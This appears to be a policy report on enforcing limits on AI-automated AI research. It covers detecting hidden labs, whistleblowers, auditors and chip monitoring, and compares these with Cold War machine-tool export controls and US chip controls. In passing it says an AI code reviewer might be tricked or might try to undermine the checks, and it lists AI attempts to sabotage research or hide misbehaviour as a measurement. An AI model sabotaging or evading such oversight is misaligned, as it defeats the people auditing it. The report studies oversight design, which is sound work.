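Inspectors would struggle to find so few chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how visible a data centre is at different sizes, if nobody tries to hide it:

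- With the power of 10,000 H100s, it uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot.
- With 1,000, its cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.
- With 100, it fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

The 10,000 figure is based on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may be better at finding data centres than it suggests, but a government could also be better at hiding them. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

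Barnett's estimate probably underestimates the resources that research takes, because it leaves out failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that an idea still helps in a large model. Scher notes that engineers at AI companies often see promising ideas fail when they try them at larger scale.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that how much an idea helps also depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from innovations that help large models more.

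The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth of the computing power of the design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and only about 1/29 to reach a higher level. A hidden laboratory with a few chips would therefore miss much of the benefit of such an idea. But these experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

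The transformer also shows why small laboratories still matter. According to Barnett, its inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A hidden laboratory could have made the same discovery, even if it needed far more chips to exploit it.

The amount of hardware used to test new AI ideas has roughly doubled each year. If that continued, testing a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors could find a cluster of that size much more easily than one of eight, but it would still be only a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably spot.

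### Protected whistleblowers

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. An informant can reveal a project that no satellite could detect and explain what the work is for. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Employees of AI companies have had less protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried Kokotajlo and other employees were not illegal.

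Unlike a voluntary limit, a legal use limit would partly fix this, because breaking it would be an offence that employees could report. The details of the law would also matter. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's AI safety law left fewer people protected and weakened its safeguards.

The MIRI draft treaty goes further by cancelling any contract that would stop people from reporting violations, banning retaliation, and offering asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues hesitate over cash rewards, which governments might see as paying their citizens to defect.

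Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 98% with 200 people, 64% with 50, and 10% with five. A small group of committed researchers could easily keep a violation secret, especially if AI agents did most of the work.

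Someone also has to act on the report. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. CoCom's veto had the same weakness, but a veto over inspections would do more harm.

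### Resident auditors and automated code review

Scher suggests that auditors work full time inside the developers that governments already know about. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor could attend meetings, question staff and notice when a team's work didn't match its stated purpose.

However, auditors cannot read everything. Suppose a company makes 4,000 changes to its code each day and the auditors check 40 of them at random. If a forbidden project needs 300 changes, there is about a 95% chance that the auditors will check at least one of them. But they would still have to recognise that it belongs to a forbidden project, and a single change to a training program may look like routine maintenance.

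An AI system could review all the code, experiment logs and research documents for signs of forbidden research, and pass only those findings to human auditors. Using both makes sense because the AI system can connect hundreds of small changes and the auditors can ask the engineers what the changes were for.

Having an AI model review a company's code would probably catch a company that broke the rules by accident, or a team that broke them without telling management. It would be less effective against a company determined to cheat, which could keep a second set of code on machines outside the system. Inspectors would have to confirm that all relevant code was reviewed. They would also need to trust the model, which might be tricked or might itself try to undermine the checks.

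### Monitoring chips and hosted models

Inspectors could also monitor what chips are doing. Training a model usually requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, and the two can differ in their use of power and memory. Inspectors could use these differences to detect a large training run in a data centre that was supposed to be serving customers. The differences are less useful for telling a forbidden experiment from a permitted one, since the chips may behave in much the same way in both cases.

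Inspectors could review the code for training runs in monitored data centres, looking for methods that nobody had used before. This is one of Scher's more promising ideas, because it would catch a group that discovered a better algorithm on a few hidden chips and then used it on a large monitored cluster. The check would miss a group with enough hidden chips to do both in secret.

Developers can use classifiers to screen the requests and answers of models they host, as Anthropic already does. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the subjects they screen for, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers every copy of a model. Users could also disguise their requests. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, someone could also use a stolen or open-weight copy to do the same research on an unmonitored cluster.

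The draft treaty tries to close this gap by moving all groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the threshold for monitoring a training run and two years to reach the threshold for banning one. But half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, so a lot of research could continue outside the monitored facilities.

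### Privacy and trade secrets

A government that monitors research more closely also intrudes more on people who have done nothing wrong. Scher's list includes software that records what researchers do on their work devices, and secure offices where they cannot bring their own phones. The draft treaty adds interviews and checks on where researchers work.

The number of people monitored would depend on who counts as a relevant researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring only the companies' technical staff would resemble the security rules for some defence jobs, while monitoring millions of people would be mass surveillance. Scher warns that governments could misuse monitoring powers for political repression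 or to suppress legitimate research.

Companies would worry most about their methods leaking. An algorithmic secret can be small enough for an auditor to remember, and under the draft treaty the auditors would come from the United States and China. American companies would have to show Chinese auditors work that their Chinese competitors want, and Chinese companies would have to do the same for American auditors. Russia's use of information shared under the Wassenaar Arrangement for intelligence gathering suggests that this fear is reasonable.

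Automated review could help protect secrets, since it could report a violation without showing the auditors the code. Other safeguards include letting a researcher's own government supervise interviews and giving foreign inspectors less access to military sites. Each of these safeguards limits what inspectors can learn, which also makes violations easier to hide.

### When AI systems do the research

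A secret project today needs people who can advance AI, and a government might notice if several of the best-known researchers disappeared from their jobs. There would be no such disappearances to notice if AI models were doing the research instead. Anyone with the weights can copy a model, and small models can run on ordinary computers. Scher argues that once models can do nearly all the research, a secret project needs only chips.

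AI agents are easier to watch when they work for a known company. They leave detailed logs, and Chan and colleagues point out that continuous monitoring is practical for agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. Recording everything an agent does raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to an engineer, although the logs would still contain some of the engineer's instructions.

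Automation makes declared companies easier to inspect but hidden projects harder to find. Easier inspection would help enforce a limit on using AI for AI research as long as the best models stayed on their developers' computers. If the weights of a model that could do AI research leaked, the difficulty of finding hidden projects would probably matter more.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

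Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He assumes a system like the draft treaty's, with limits on training, monitored chips and restrictions on research. He then describes how it could become unworkable:

1. Chips spread too widely to track, through smuggling, sales to many small buyers and secret government stockpiles.
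2. Training needs fewer chips, or developers learn to train one model across many small sites.
3. A developer trains a dangerous model. This might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could then run it. Training creates many copies, so nobody can prove that the developer has deleted them all.
4. The weights leak or the developer publishes them. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

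These steps could happen in a different order, and each can make the others worse. Meanwhile, political support for restraint could weaken as people come to depend on AI, as AI companies gain influence and as rival governments refuse inspections. Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of the political changes, but that better algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo.

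The second step could come quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model now needs a data centre with 10,000 H100s, 100 would be enough after about four years at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. The site would shrink from one that satellites can usually see to one that fits in a container.

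Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help develop other dangerous models, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. By that definition, the models that were speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026 may already have been close to the third step. Barnett says nobody knows where the point of no return is, and concludes that governments should act early.

He recommends five measures that would keep the option of restraint open:

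- finding and tracking existing AI chips, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips
- keeping chip production in the hands of a few suppliers
- developing reliable ways to monitor what chips are used for
- requiring developers to report their models' capabilities, including progress in automating AI research, with whistleblower protections and possibly resident inspectors
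- building enough trust between the United States and China for mutual inspections.

None of these measures would stop AI development, so a government could support them without deciding that a halt is necessary. Barnett accepts that they are less useful to a government that would settle for much less than near certainty. A use limit meant only to buy time could work despite some hidden research, provided that research was much slower than the research the limit prevented.

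### Measuring AI research automation

Before governments can enforce a limit on automation, they need to know how much of it is happening. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements, including tests of models, staff surveys and records that companies already keep. Several of them would show outsiders things that a benchmark cannot:

| Measurement | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
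| How the company divides its computing power | Whether its own AI agents are using more of it | More efficient agents use less |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Larger training runs also raise it |
| AI's role in major decisions | Whether AI helps choose what to train or release | Staff may understate it |
| Lists of what agents may do without approval | How much authority the company gives them | Human approval may be a formality |
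| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are checking AI's work instead of doing their own | Priorities may have changed for other reasons |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the work needs closer supervision | Some attempts go undetected |

Computing's share of spending is one of the easiest measures to collect, because companies already keep the accounts. Figures on how companies divide their computing power would reveal more, but they are among the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets and show how fast automation was spreading, but an enforcer would need each company's own figures to find a violation.

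Another problem is that most of the measurements record automation that has already happened. If people still do one essential task, such as choosing the direction of research, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measurements. A rule that took effect only when the measurements reached a certain level could come too late.

Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. A use limit would give them more reason to do so, because they could be penalised for what they reported. Outside organisations could run the staff surveys and check some of the results, but METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a company can give evaluators access and still keep the most important evidence from the public.

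Comparing several measurements would make false reports harder to sustain. Suppose a company says that people still do most of its research, but its own AI agents have gone from using 10% of its computing power to 30% in a year, and its researchers now spend most of their time reviewing AI's work. Neither fact would prove a violation, but together they would give an auditor good reason to ask for the agents' logs.

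## Measuring what leaks and what rivals build for themselves

Catching a violator shows that someone broke a control, but not how well the control works. A rival can also get what it wants legally, by buying it from a country outside the agreement or by making its own. To judge a control, officials have to estimate how far it sets the rival back despite violations and these legal alternatives.

### Four ways round a control

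| Route | Machine tools | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | A shipyard gets a milling machine under a false description | A banned developer uses a hosted model through another company's account |
| Theft or copying | Engineers take a foreign machine apart or work from stolen drawings | A thief takes a model's weights, or a rival trains its own model on the answers |
| Outside suppliers | A factory buys a Swiss or Swedish machine | A laboratory downloads an open-weight model from a country outside the limit |
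| Domestic substitution | A country designs and builds its own machine | A developer trains its own model, on chips made at home if necessary |

These routes leave different traces. *Reassessing Cold War Europe* distinguishes channels negotiated by a technology's owner from copying and espionage, which often happen without the owner's knowledge. A diverted machine has a seller with a contract and shipping papers, even if the papers are false, while a copied machine may leave no record in the country that invented it.

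Supply from countries outside CoCom is easier to see but harder to judge. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* names Switzerland and Sweden as major alternative sources of some items on CoCom's lists. Both stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality, but they cooperated informally and avoided sales that might cause a serious confrontation. Soviet factories therefore could not always buy a Swiss machine, even when it was as good as an American one.

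### Why seizures say little

Suppose customs officers seize 20 smuggled machines in a year. Another 20 got through if the officers catch half of all smuggled machines, but 380 did if they catch only 5%. A rise in seizures could mean that smuggling has grown or that officers are catching a larger share of it.

Counting what gets through is not enough either, because the buyer may not use it. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) reported that Soviet collectors obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of Western hardware and about 100,000 documents a year for military research. Soviet projects used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents.

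A proper measure compares what the target has with what it would have had without the control. Suppose a country would have bought 50 advanced machines from CoCom's members. Under the control, it smuggles in 5, copies 5, buys 15 from neutral countries and builds 15 at home. The control leaves it with 10 fewer machines, not 50 fewer, and customs records would help mainly in counting the 5 it smuggled. If the home-built machines arrive three years late or cut less accurately, this count understates the control's effect.

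The 50 is the hardest number to find because nobody observes it. In the 1970s, Western machines made up perhaps 4 to 6% of Soviet capital equipment. *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), attributes the low share to a shortage of foreign currency, a Soviet policy of avoiding dependence on the West, and export controls. The first two factors would still have held purchases down without the controls.

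### Britain's ban on exporting machinery

Britain tried to control both machines and the people who understood them long before CoCom. Parliament banned exports of textile tools in 1774. By 1786 it had added metalworking equipment and the tools for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. Other laws barred skilled workers from emigrating and penalized anyone who recruited them to work abroad. In 1799 Parliament extended those penalties to anyone who recruited coal miners. It lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

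*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the policy, to show that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with a set of cutlery tools. American customs officers wondered how he had left England without swearing a false oath. Mearbeck replied with a line of satirical verse blaming whoever imposes an oath, and the officers laughed and wrote it down. Jeremy found few documented cases like this one, as one would expect if most of the lies succeeded.

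*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, an unsigned blog post that summarises Jeremy's article, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it against discovery. Insurance premiums are a better guide to leakage than a list of seizures. For example, an insurer who charges 10% of a cargo's value and stays in business must expect fewer than one cargo in ten to be seized.

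Even a reliable smuggling rate would not show how much the ban delayed foreign industry. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy's study of the Philadelphia region between 1770 and 1820, found that market forces, technical constraints, and official efforts to help or hinder American manufacturers all influenced when they adopted British machines. If a Philadelphia mill installed a machine ten years after a Manchester mill did, the ban might explain all, some, or none of the delay.

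The most important route for leaks also changed. According to the blog post, the key knowledge moved from individual artisans to small teams of specialists and then into machine tools, but British policymakers were slow to recognise the growing importance of blueprints and hardware. Counting emigrants would therefore have measured a shrinking share of the leaks.

### The Soviet machine-tool industry

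The number of machine tools in the Soviet Union was a misleading guide to what its factories could make. In the early 1970s, the country had about a third more metal-cutting machine tools than the United States, and more machine tools in total than any other country. But more than 60% of Soviet machine tools were mass-produced models whose design had barely changed in years. A factory that needed a specialised machine often had to build it itself, and had no reason to share the design. Popper (1990) adds in *The Prospects for Modernizing Soviet Industry* that by the late 1980s, repair work took up a quarter of the country's machine tools.

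Ordinary Soviet lathes, drills and milling machines were similar to Western ones, though many were slower, less precise or less durable. The largest gap was in numerical control, because Soviet electronics had fallen behind in the 1960s. In 1968 two ministries decided to catch up. Soviet output of numerically controlled machines rose from 200 that year to about 2,500 in 1971, more than the United States produced. The 200 machines made in 1968 equaled about 7% of American output, which implies that the United States made nearly 2,900 that year and that its output must have fallen by 1971.

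Foreign help made this growth possible. From 1968 the Soviet Union signed agreements with Japanese, French and West German firms, and it worked more closely with East Germany, a leader in computer numerical control. The Office of Technology Assessment found no sign that Soviet engineers had improved on the technology they received. Soviet engineers also had great difficulty copying Western grinding and gear-cutting machines. When Western governments loosened their controls in the 1970s, advanced models made up a larger share of Soviet machine-tool imports, which suggests the controls had been blocking some sales.

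Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute and the Wharton School used a model to estimate how much Western equipment helped the whole Soviet economy. In the model, if Western exports had stayed at their 1968 level, the Soviet Union would have had 20% less Western equipment by 1973, and its economy would have grown by 29.6% over the period instead of 32.1%. At those rates, it would have reached the same level of output about four months later.

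The four-month figure is the effect of the additional imports that the Soviet Union received, not the effect of CoCom, and most of those imports were not machine tools. Other researchers used the same data and found no significant difference in productivity between Western and Soviet equipment. If they were right, the imports' benefit was less than four months.

US intelligence thought the Soviet Union wasted much of what it bought. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) cites a survey of eight British machine-tool manufacturers, which found that Soviet buyers took more than twice as long as Western ones to go from first inquiry to production. The CIA concluded that imported technology rarely spread through the civilian economy and that Soviet technical progress still came mostly from domestic research. Defence and energy projects were the main exceptions, because officials could push their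 orders through.

Popper similarly expected the same machine to produce less in a Soviet plant than in a Western one. But American companies had this problem too. General Motors put $500 million of robots and computers into its Hamtramck factory, which barely matched the quality and productivity of a conventionally equipped plant run on Toyota's methods.

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet leaders tried to modernise industry by investing heavily in their own machine builders. The CIA's *The Soviet Machine-Building Complex* notes that orders for Western machinery stayed relatively low, so export controls had fewer purchases to block. Douglas Kreshover, a CIA analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, expected the technology gap to widen in the 1990s if the modernisation programme failed.

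### What theft and copying saved

The Soviet Union ran two programmes to get round the controls, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. One collected documents and single pieces of equipment for weapons designers to study or copy. The other diverted larger quantities of manufacturing equipment, including machining equipment, for direct use on production lines.

Soviet officials kept their own estimates of what the first programme saved, and Western governments obtained some of these. Documents about the radar on the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of development. Stolen technology could shorten a weapons research project by up to five years if the project was at an early stage, or by up to two if it was well advanced. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate such savings to make themselves look important, although the Pentagon thought the estimates of money saved were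 conservative.

These years do not translate directly into a smaller Western lead. According to the same Pentagon paper, the basic time needed to bring an advanced weapon into service stayed about the same. The Soviet Union used the savings to make its weapons more sophisticated and start additional projects.

Copying also had limits. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor, but the Pentagon expected copying to become much harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the manufacturing process. The CIA argued that engineers who study a foreign machine can see what its designers did, but may be unable to develop it further because they have not done the designing themselves.

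### How long a delay the evidence supports

None of these studies isolates the effect of the controls on machine tools, but two of their figures allow a rough estimate. East European officials said that copying a Western product took five to seven years, from the start of the work until a factory was ready to make it in useful quantities. The CIA found that an import generally took two to seven years from the first expression of interest to operation in a factory. The midpoints of these ranges are six years and four and a half years, so a control that forced a Soviet ministry to copy a machine it could otherwise have bought would have delayed it by about a year and a half.

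The delay could have been as long as five years for a military factory that would have received its import quickly, or zero for a civilian factory that would have left the machine in its crate. It would have been longer for machines that Soviet engineers could not copy, such as the best grinders, unless a neutral country sold them one. The two ranges also measure slightly different things, because an import equips only one factory while a successful copy can equip many.

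The evidence therefore suggests a delay of perhaps one to five years for the most advanced types of machine tool, and little or none for ordinary ones. For the economy as a whole, the effect was probably closer to months than years.

Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, are more sceptical. They point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the technology gap did not close. They attribute the gap mainly to Soviet failings, and say that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls found no substantial evidence of one.

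This test is useful but not decisive. If an import took up to seven years to become productive, much of the benefit of relaxing the controls would have arrived just as Washington tightened them. A constant gap also means Soviet technology was advancing as fast as American technology, and imports may have helped. Levin and colleagues still favour strict controls on a short list of militarily sensitive items, where a delay of a few years would matter most.

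### When another supplier takes over

Russia's recent experience shows how quickly an outside supplier can fill a gap and how hard the result is to measure. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments tried to cut Russia off from advanced machine tools. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russian Machine Tool Industry* (2025) reports that China supplied 20% of Russia's foreign machine tools before the invasion, 62% at the end of 2022 and 71% in 2024. The Jamestown Foundation's *Lagging Production of Machine Tools and Parts Plagues Russian Military Industrial Complex* puts China's share lower, at 11% in 2021 and 43% in 2022. Both show China's share rising sharply, but their figures for 2022 differ by almost 20 percentage points.

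The Jamestown Foundation judges that Chinese and Taiwanese machines could not fully replace the advanced equipment that Russia used to buy from the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2022, the number of metalworking machines Russia imported fell by 21% and their total value fell by 30%, so the average price fell from about $71,000 to $63,000. This drop is consistent with a shift to simpler machines, though prices can change for other reasons.

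Russia also kept the machines it already had. StateWatch's *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified 1,400 Western machine tools at 160 Russian weapons plants. About 80% of them had probably arrived before the invasion. Sanctions could not remove these machines, but could make spare parts and software for them harder to get.

### How AI abilities reach rivals

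Open-weight models play a role in AI like that of neutral suppliers in machine tools. By late 2026 the best of them, many from Chinese developers, were some months behind the leading hosted models. A laboratory that a hosted service turns away can therefore still use AI, but with tools some months behind the best. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, just as nobody can recall the Western machines in Russian factories.

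One way to measure this gap is to count the months between a leading hosted model reaching a score on a set of tests and an open-weight model matching it. The result depends on the tests. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 at finding certain software vulnerabilities, but that does not show that the two were equally useful for AI research. Public scores also leave out models that developers use internally but have not released.

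Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, resembles copying a machine from a sample. In January 2025, DeepSeek published several small models that it had openly trained on the answers of its own, much larger R1 model. Distillation takes little compute because the stronger model has already found good answers, which is the hard part.

The copy is usually weaker than the original, and it best learns the kinds of task that those answers covered. The answers do not show how the stronger model's developer trained it, so a company that relies on distillation may struggle, as the Soviet engineers did, to develop the technology further. But the comparison is imperfect, because a distilled model can itself help with research.

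It is hard to tell how much a rival gains in this way. The number of accounts that a developer closes for suspected distillation has the same weakness as a count of seizures. A proper test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the stronger model's answers and one without, and compare them. A developer could do this with its own models to estimate the typical benefit, but not with a rival's. Similar wording in two models' answers is also weak evidence of distillation, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text.

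Capabilities can spread through published research and staff who change employers, without anyone using a restricted model. The 36 innovations that Barnett traced in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 all had publicly available papers. Engineers who change employers also bring knowledge of failed experiments, which papers tend to leave out. A limit on hosted models affects neither route, just as Britain's ban on exporting machines did not stop a mechanic who could build one from memory.

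AI tools can also help a developer get more from inferior chips. New chips often perform below their potential because programmers have had less time to write efficient software for them. If, for example, an AI model helped a Chinese developer's engineers raise the share of their domestic chips' capacity that their programs use from 20% to 40%, the same chips would do twice as much work. Anthropic's tests of how much Claude can speed up training code suggest that models are well suited to improving software efficiency.

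A model that is good at programming can therefore weaken a control on chips. An open-weight model may be enough, so limiting hosted models would not necessarily prevent this.

### Whether chip controls widened the gap

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics argue that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient and develop their own chips, and so may have narrowed the gap with American companies. Supporters argue that Chinese developers would be closer to the lead, or ahead, if they could buy as many of the best chips as they wanted.

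Both sides cite DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, far fewer than leading American developers had. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American limits, and Washington did not ban its sale to China until October 2023. Critics see V3 as proof that scarcity encourages invention, but a talented team built it with good American chips, so it doesn't show what that team could have done without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

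The evidence from Lind and Mastanduno is also mixed. SMIC's progress with older equipment supports the critics, but the estimate that a company might need 3,000 legal chips to match 1,000 banned ones suggests that the controls imposed a substantial burden. AI tools could reduce this burden. If better software doubled the legal chips' performance but could not improve the banned chips, 1,500 legal chips would be enough.

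By 2026 the critics could point to models such as Kimi K2.7, which matched a leading American model on at least one task that worried the US government. Supporters could reply that Chinese developers had regained access to some Nvidia chips after the US allowed H20 sales in 2025, and that the strongest models were still American.

The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether the controls worked, because that depends on what the gap would have been without them. Suppose Chinese models were 12 months behind when the controls began and are 6 months behind now. If they would have been 3 months behind without the controls, the controls have added 3 months, even though the gap has halved. If they would have been 9 months behind, because nothing would have forced their developers to be efficient, the controls have backfired and narrowed the gap by 3 months.

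Levin and colleagues expect structural differences between American and Chinese research to matter more than the controls. They think Chinese firms use imported technology better than Soviet ones did, but still have some of the same organisational problems. Their report came out in April 2023, before most of the progress that critics now cite.

On balance, the controls have probably held Chinese developers back. They raised the cost of computing power. Efficient methods also help companies with plenty of chips, so American developers can benefit from them too once Chinese developers publish them. The size of the effect depends on whether chips or researchers are the main bottleneck in AI research, which is still unresolved.

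### The lag that a limit on hosted models could create

The same comparison gives an estimate for a limit that stops a rival from using the best hosted model for AI research. The rival's actual pace depends on the best substitute it can find. Suppose it would make progress at a pace of *a* with the hosted model and *b* with the substitute. After *T* months, the limit has set it back by:

*T* × (1 − *b*/*a*)

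The table applies this to a one-year limit. In the first row, the hosted model raises a laboratory's pace from 1 to 1.4, as in the earlier invented examples. In the second, it raises the pace from 1.2 to 2, in line with the rough estimate for Anthropic in October 2026.

| Help from the hosted model | Substitute gives three-quarters of the gain | Substitute gives half of the gain | No substitute |
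|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.9 months | 1.7 months | 3.4 months |
| Large | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

Because open-weight models are only some months behind, the left and middle columns seem the most realistic. In those columns, limiting hosted models for a year would set a rival back by about one to two and a half months. Diversion and distillation would shorten that delay, and for a developer with a strong model of its own it would be close to zero.

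These figures depend on a guess about how useful a slightly older model is for research. If each new model is only a little better than the last, a substitute may provide nearly all of the benefit. If models suddenly become able to do work that earlier ones could not, a laboratory six months behind could lose most of the benefit, and the lag would approach the figures in the right-hand column. The lag would stop growing as soon as someone published an open-weight model with the same ability.

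## Counting the cost to industry and research

A control can delay a rival and still do more harm than good if it damages the industry it is meant to protect. The American machine-tool industry led the world in the 1960s and shrank dramatically in the 1980s. Most of the evidence points to causes other than export controls, though critics of the controls often cite the industry as an example of such damage.

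### The decline of the American machine-tool industry

American companies' share of the world's machine tool production fell from about 28% in 1965 to less than 10% in 1986. In 1978 the United States began to import more machine tools than it exported, and in 1982 Japan became the largest producer. American manufacturers' shipments fell from about $5 billion in 1981 to about $2 billion in 1983. Imports rose from about a quarter of American purchases in 1982 to about half in 1986. Output recovered to between $4 billion and $5 billion by the mid-1990s, but after inflation that was worth much less than the $5 billion of 1981.

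*H200 a perspective on export control failures*, an essay from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, argues that the United States drove American toolmakers out of business by tightening its export controls after imported machine tools helped the Soviet Union make quieter propellers. In *H200*, a republished version of the essay, Lewis concludes that the United States should try to capture foreign markets instead.

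The dates do not fit this account well. The public learned of the Toshiba sale in March 1987, after the steepest fall in shipments. The US government had tightened controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and those controls could have done some earlier damage. But American companies lost a large part of their sales at home, where buyers needed no licence.

A rough calculation suggests that the effect was small. American companies exported roughly $500 million worth of machine tools a year in the mid-1980s. If controls cost them 10% of that, the rate a National Academies study used for many licensed exports, they lost about $50 million a year, or less than 2% of the $3 billion fall in shipments. Even if controls had halved exports, they would explain only about a sixth of the fall.

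Japanese competition explains much more. Companies such as Yamazaki Mazak and Mori Seiki made standard numerically controlled lathes and milling machines in large batches, at prices that small workshops could afford. Many Japanese manufacturers bought their controllers from one company, Fanuc, which kept costs down and made it easier for machinists to switch between brands. Several leading American companies instead built complex machines to order for aircraft and car manufacturers. Air Force money had helped to create numerical control, but it may also have drawn American companies towards expensive equipment that few civilian customers needed.

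Demand for machine tools also swings sharply. Suppose a factory replaces five machines a year and adds five more when business is growing. If growth stops, its orders fall by half, and if it also puts off replacements, it orders nothing. American toolmakers protected themselves by letting orders pile up in good years instead of adding capacity. In the boom of the late 1970s, some customers waited more than a year for a machine, while Japanese importers could deliver from stock. The recession of the early 1980s then cut orders just as these competitors had become established.

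The strong dollar made matters worse, though it explains less of Japan's success than one might expect. Between 1980 and early 1985 the dollar rose on average by about half against other major currencies, but by much less against the yen. Imports were still gaining in 1986, after the dollar had begun to fall.

Most of the industry's companies were also small, and few could pay for both new electronics and a worldwide sales network. They mainly asked Washington for protection from imports, and the Reagan administration negotiated limits on Japanese and Taiwanese machine tools that took effect in 1987. Export controls probably hurt a few makers of advanced machines badly, including some that lost Chinese orders to European competitors in the 1990s, but the controls were a minor cause of the industry's decline.

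### The National Academies' estimate

Across all industries, the cost of export controls was larger. The best-known figure comes from *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a 1987 study by the consultant William Finan for a National Academies panel. Finan put the direct cost to the US economy in 1985 at $9.3 billion and job losses at 188,000. With knock-on effects on other businesses, the cost rose to $17.1 billion, or about 0.4% of national output. Machine tools were among the six product groups that bore most of the competitive cost.

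| Component | Cost in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | $5.9 billion |
| Lost sales to communist countries | $1.4 billion |
| Companies' administrative costs | $0.5 billion |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 billion |
| Sales that officials refused to license | $0.5 billion |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion |

The largest item, $5.9 billion, rests on evidence from a single type of product. The US government first loosened and then tightened its interpretation of the rules on analytic instruments, which laboratories use to identify substances, so Finan could compare exports under the two interpretations. The controls seemed to reduce exports of these instruments by 7–12%. Finan applied a rate of 10% to all individually licensed exports to CoCom countries other than Canada, and a higher rate where American licensing was more of an obstacle. Finan applied half the rate to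 exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and a tenth of the rate to exports that needed no application. Using 7% or 12% instead of 10% would have changed the estimate to about $4.1 billion or $7.1 billion.

Finan had even less evidence for communist countries. Western Europe and Japan sold the Soviet bloc about $14.4 billion of manufactured goods that needed no individual licence. Finan assumed that American companies could have won about 10% of these sales if US rules had been closer to those of its allies.

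Finan thought the total was conservative because it left out customers who stopped buying American goods over the longer term and foreign manufacturers who avoided American parts. The Los Angeles Times article *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the panel "heard repeatedly" in Europe that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States.

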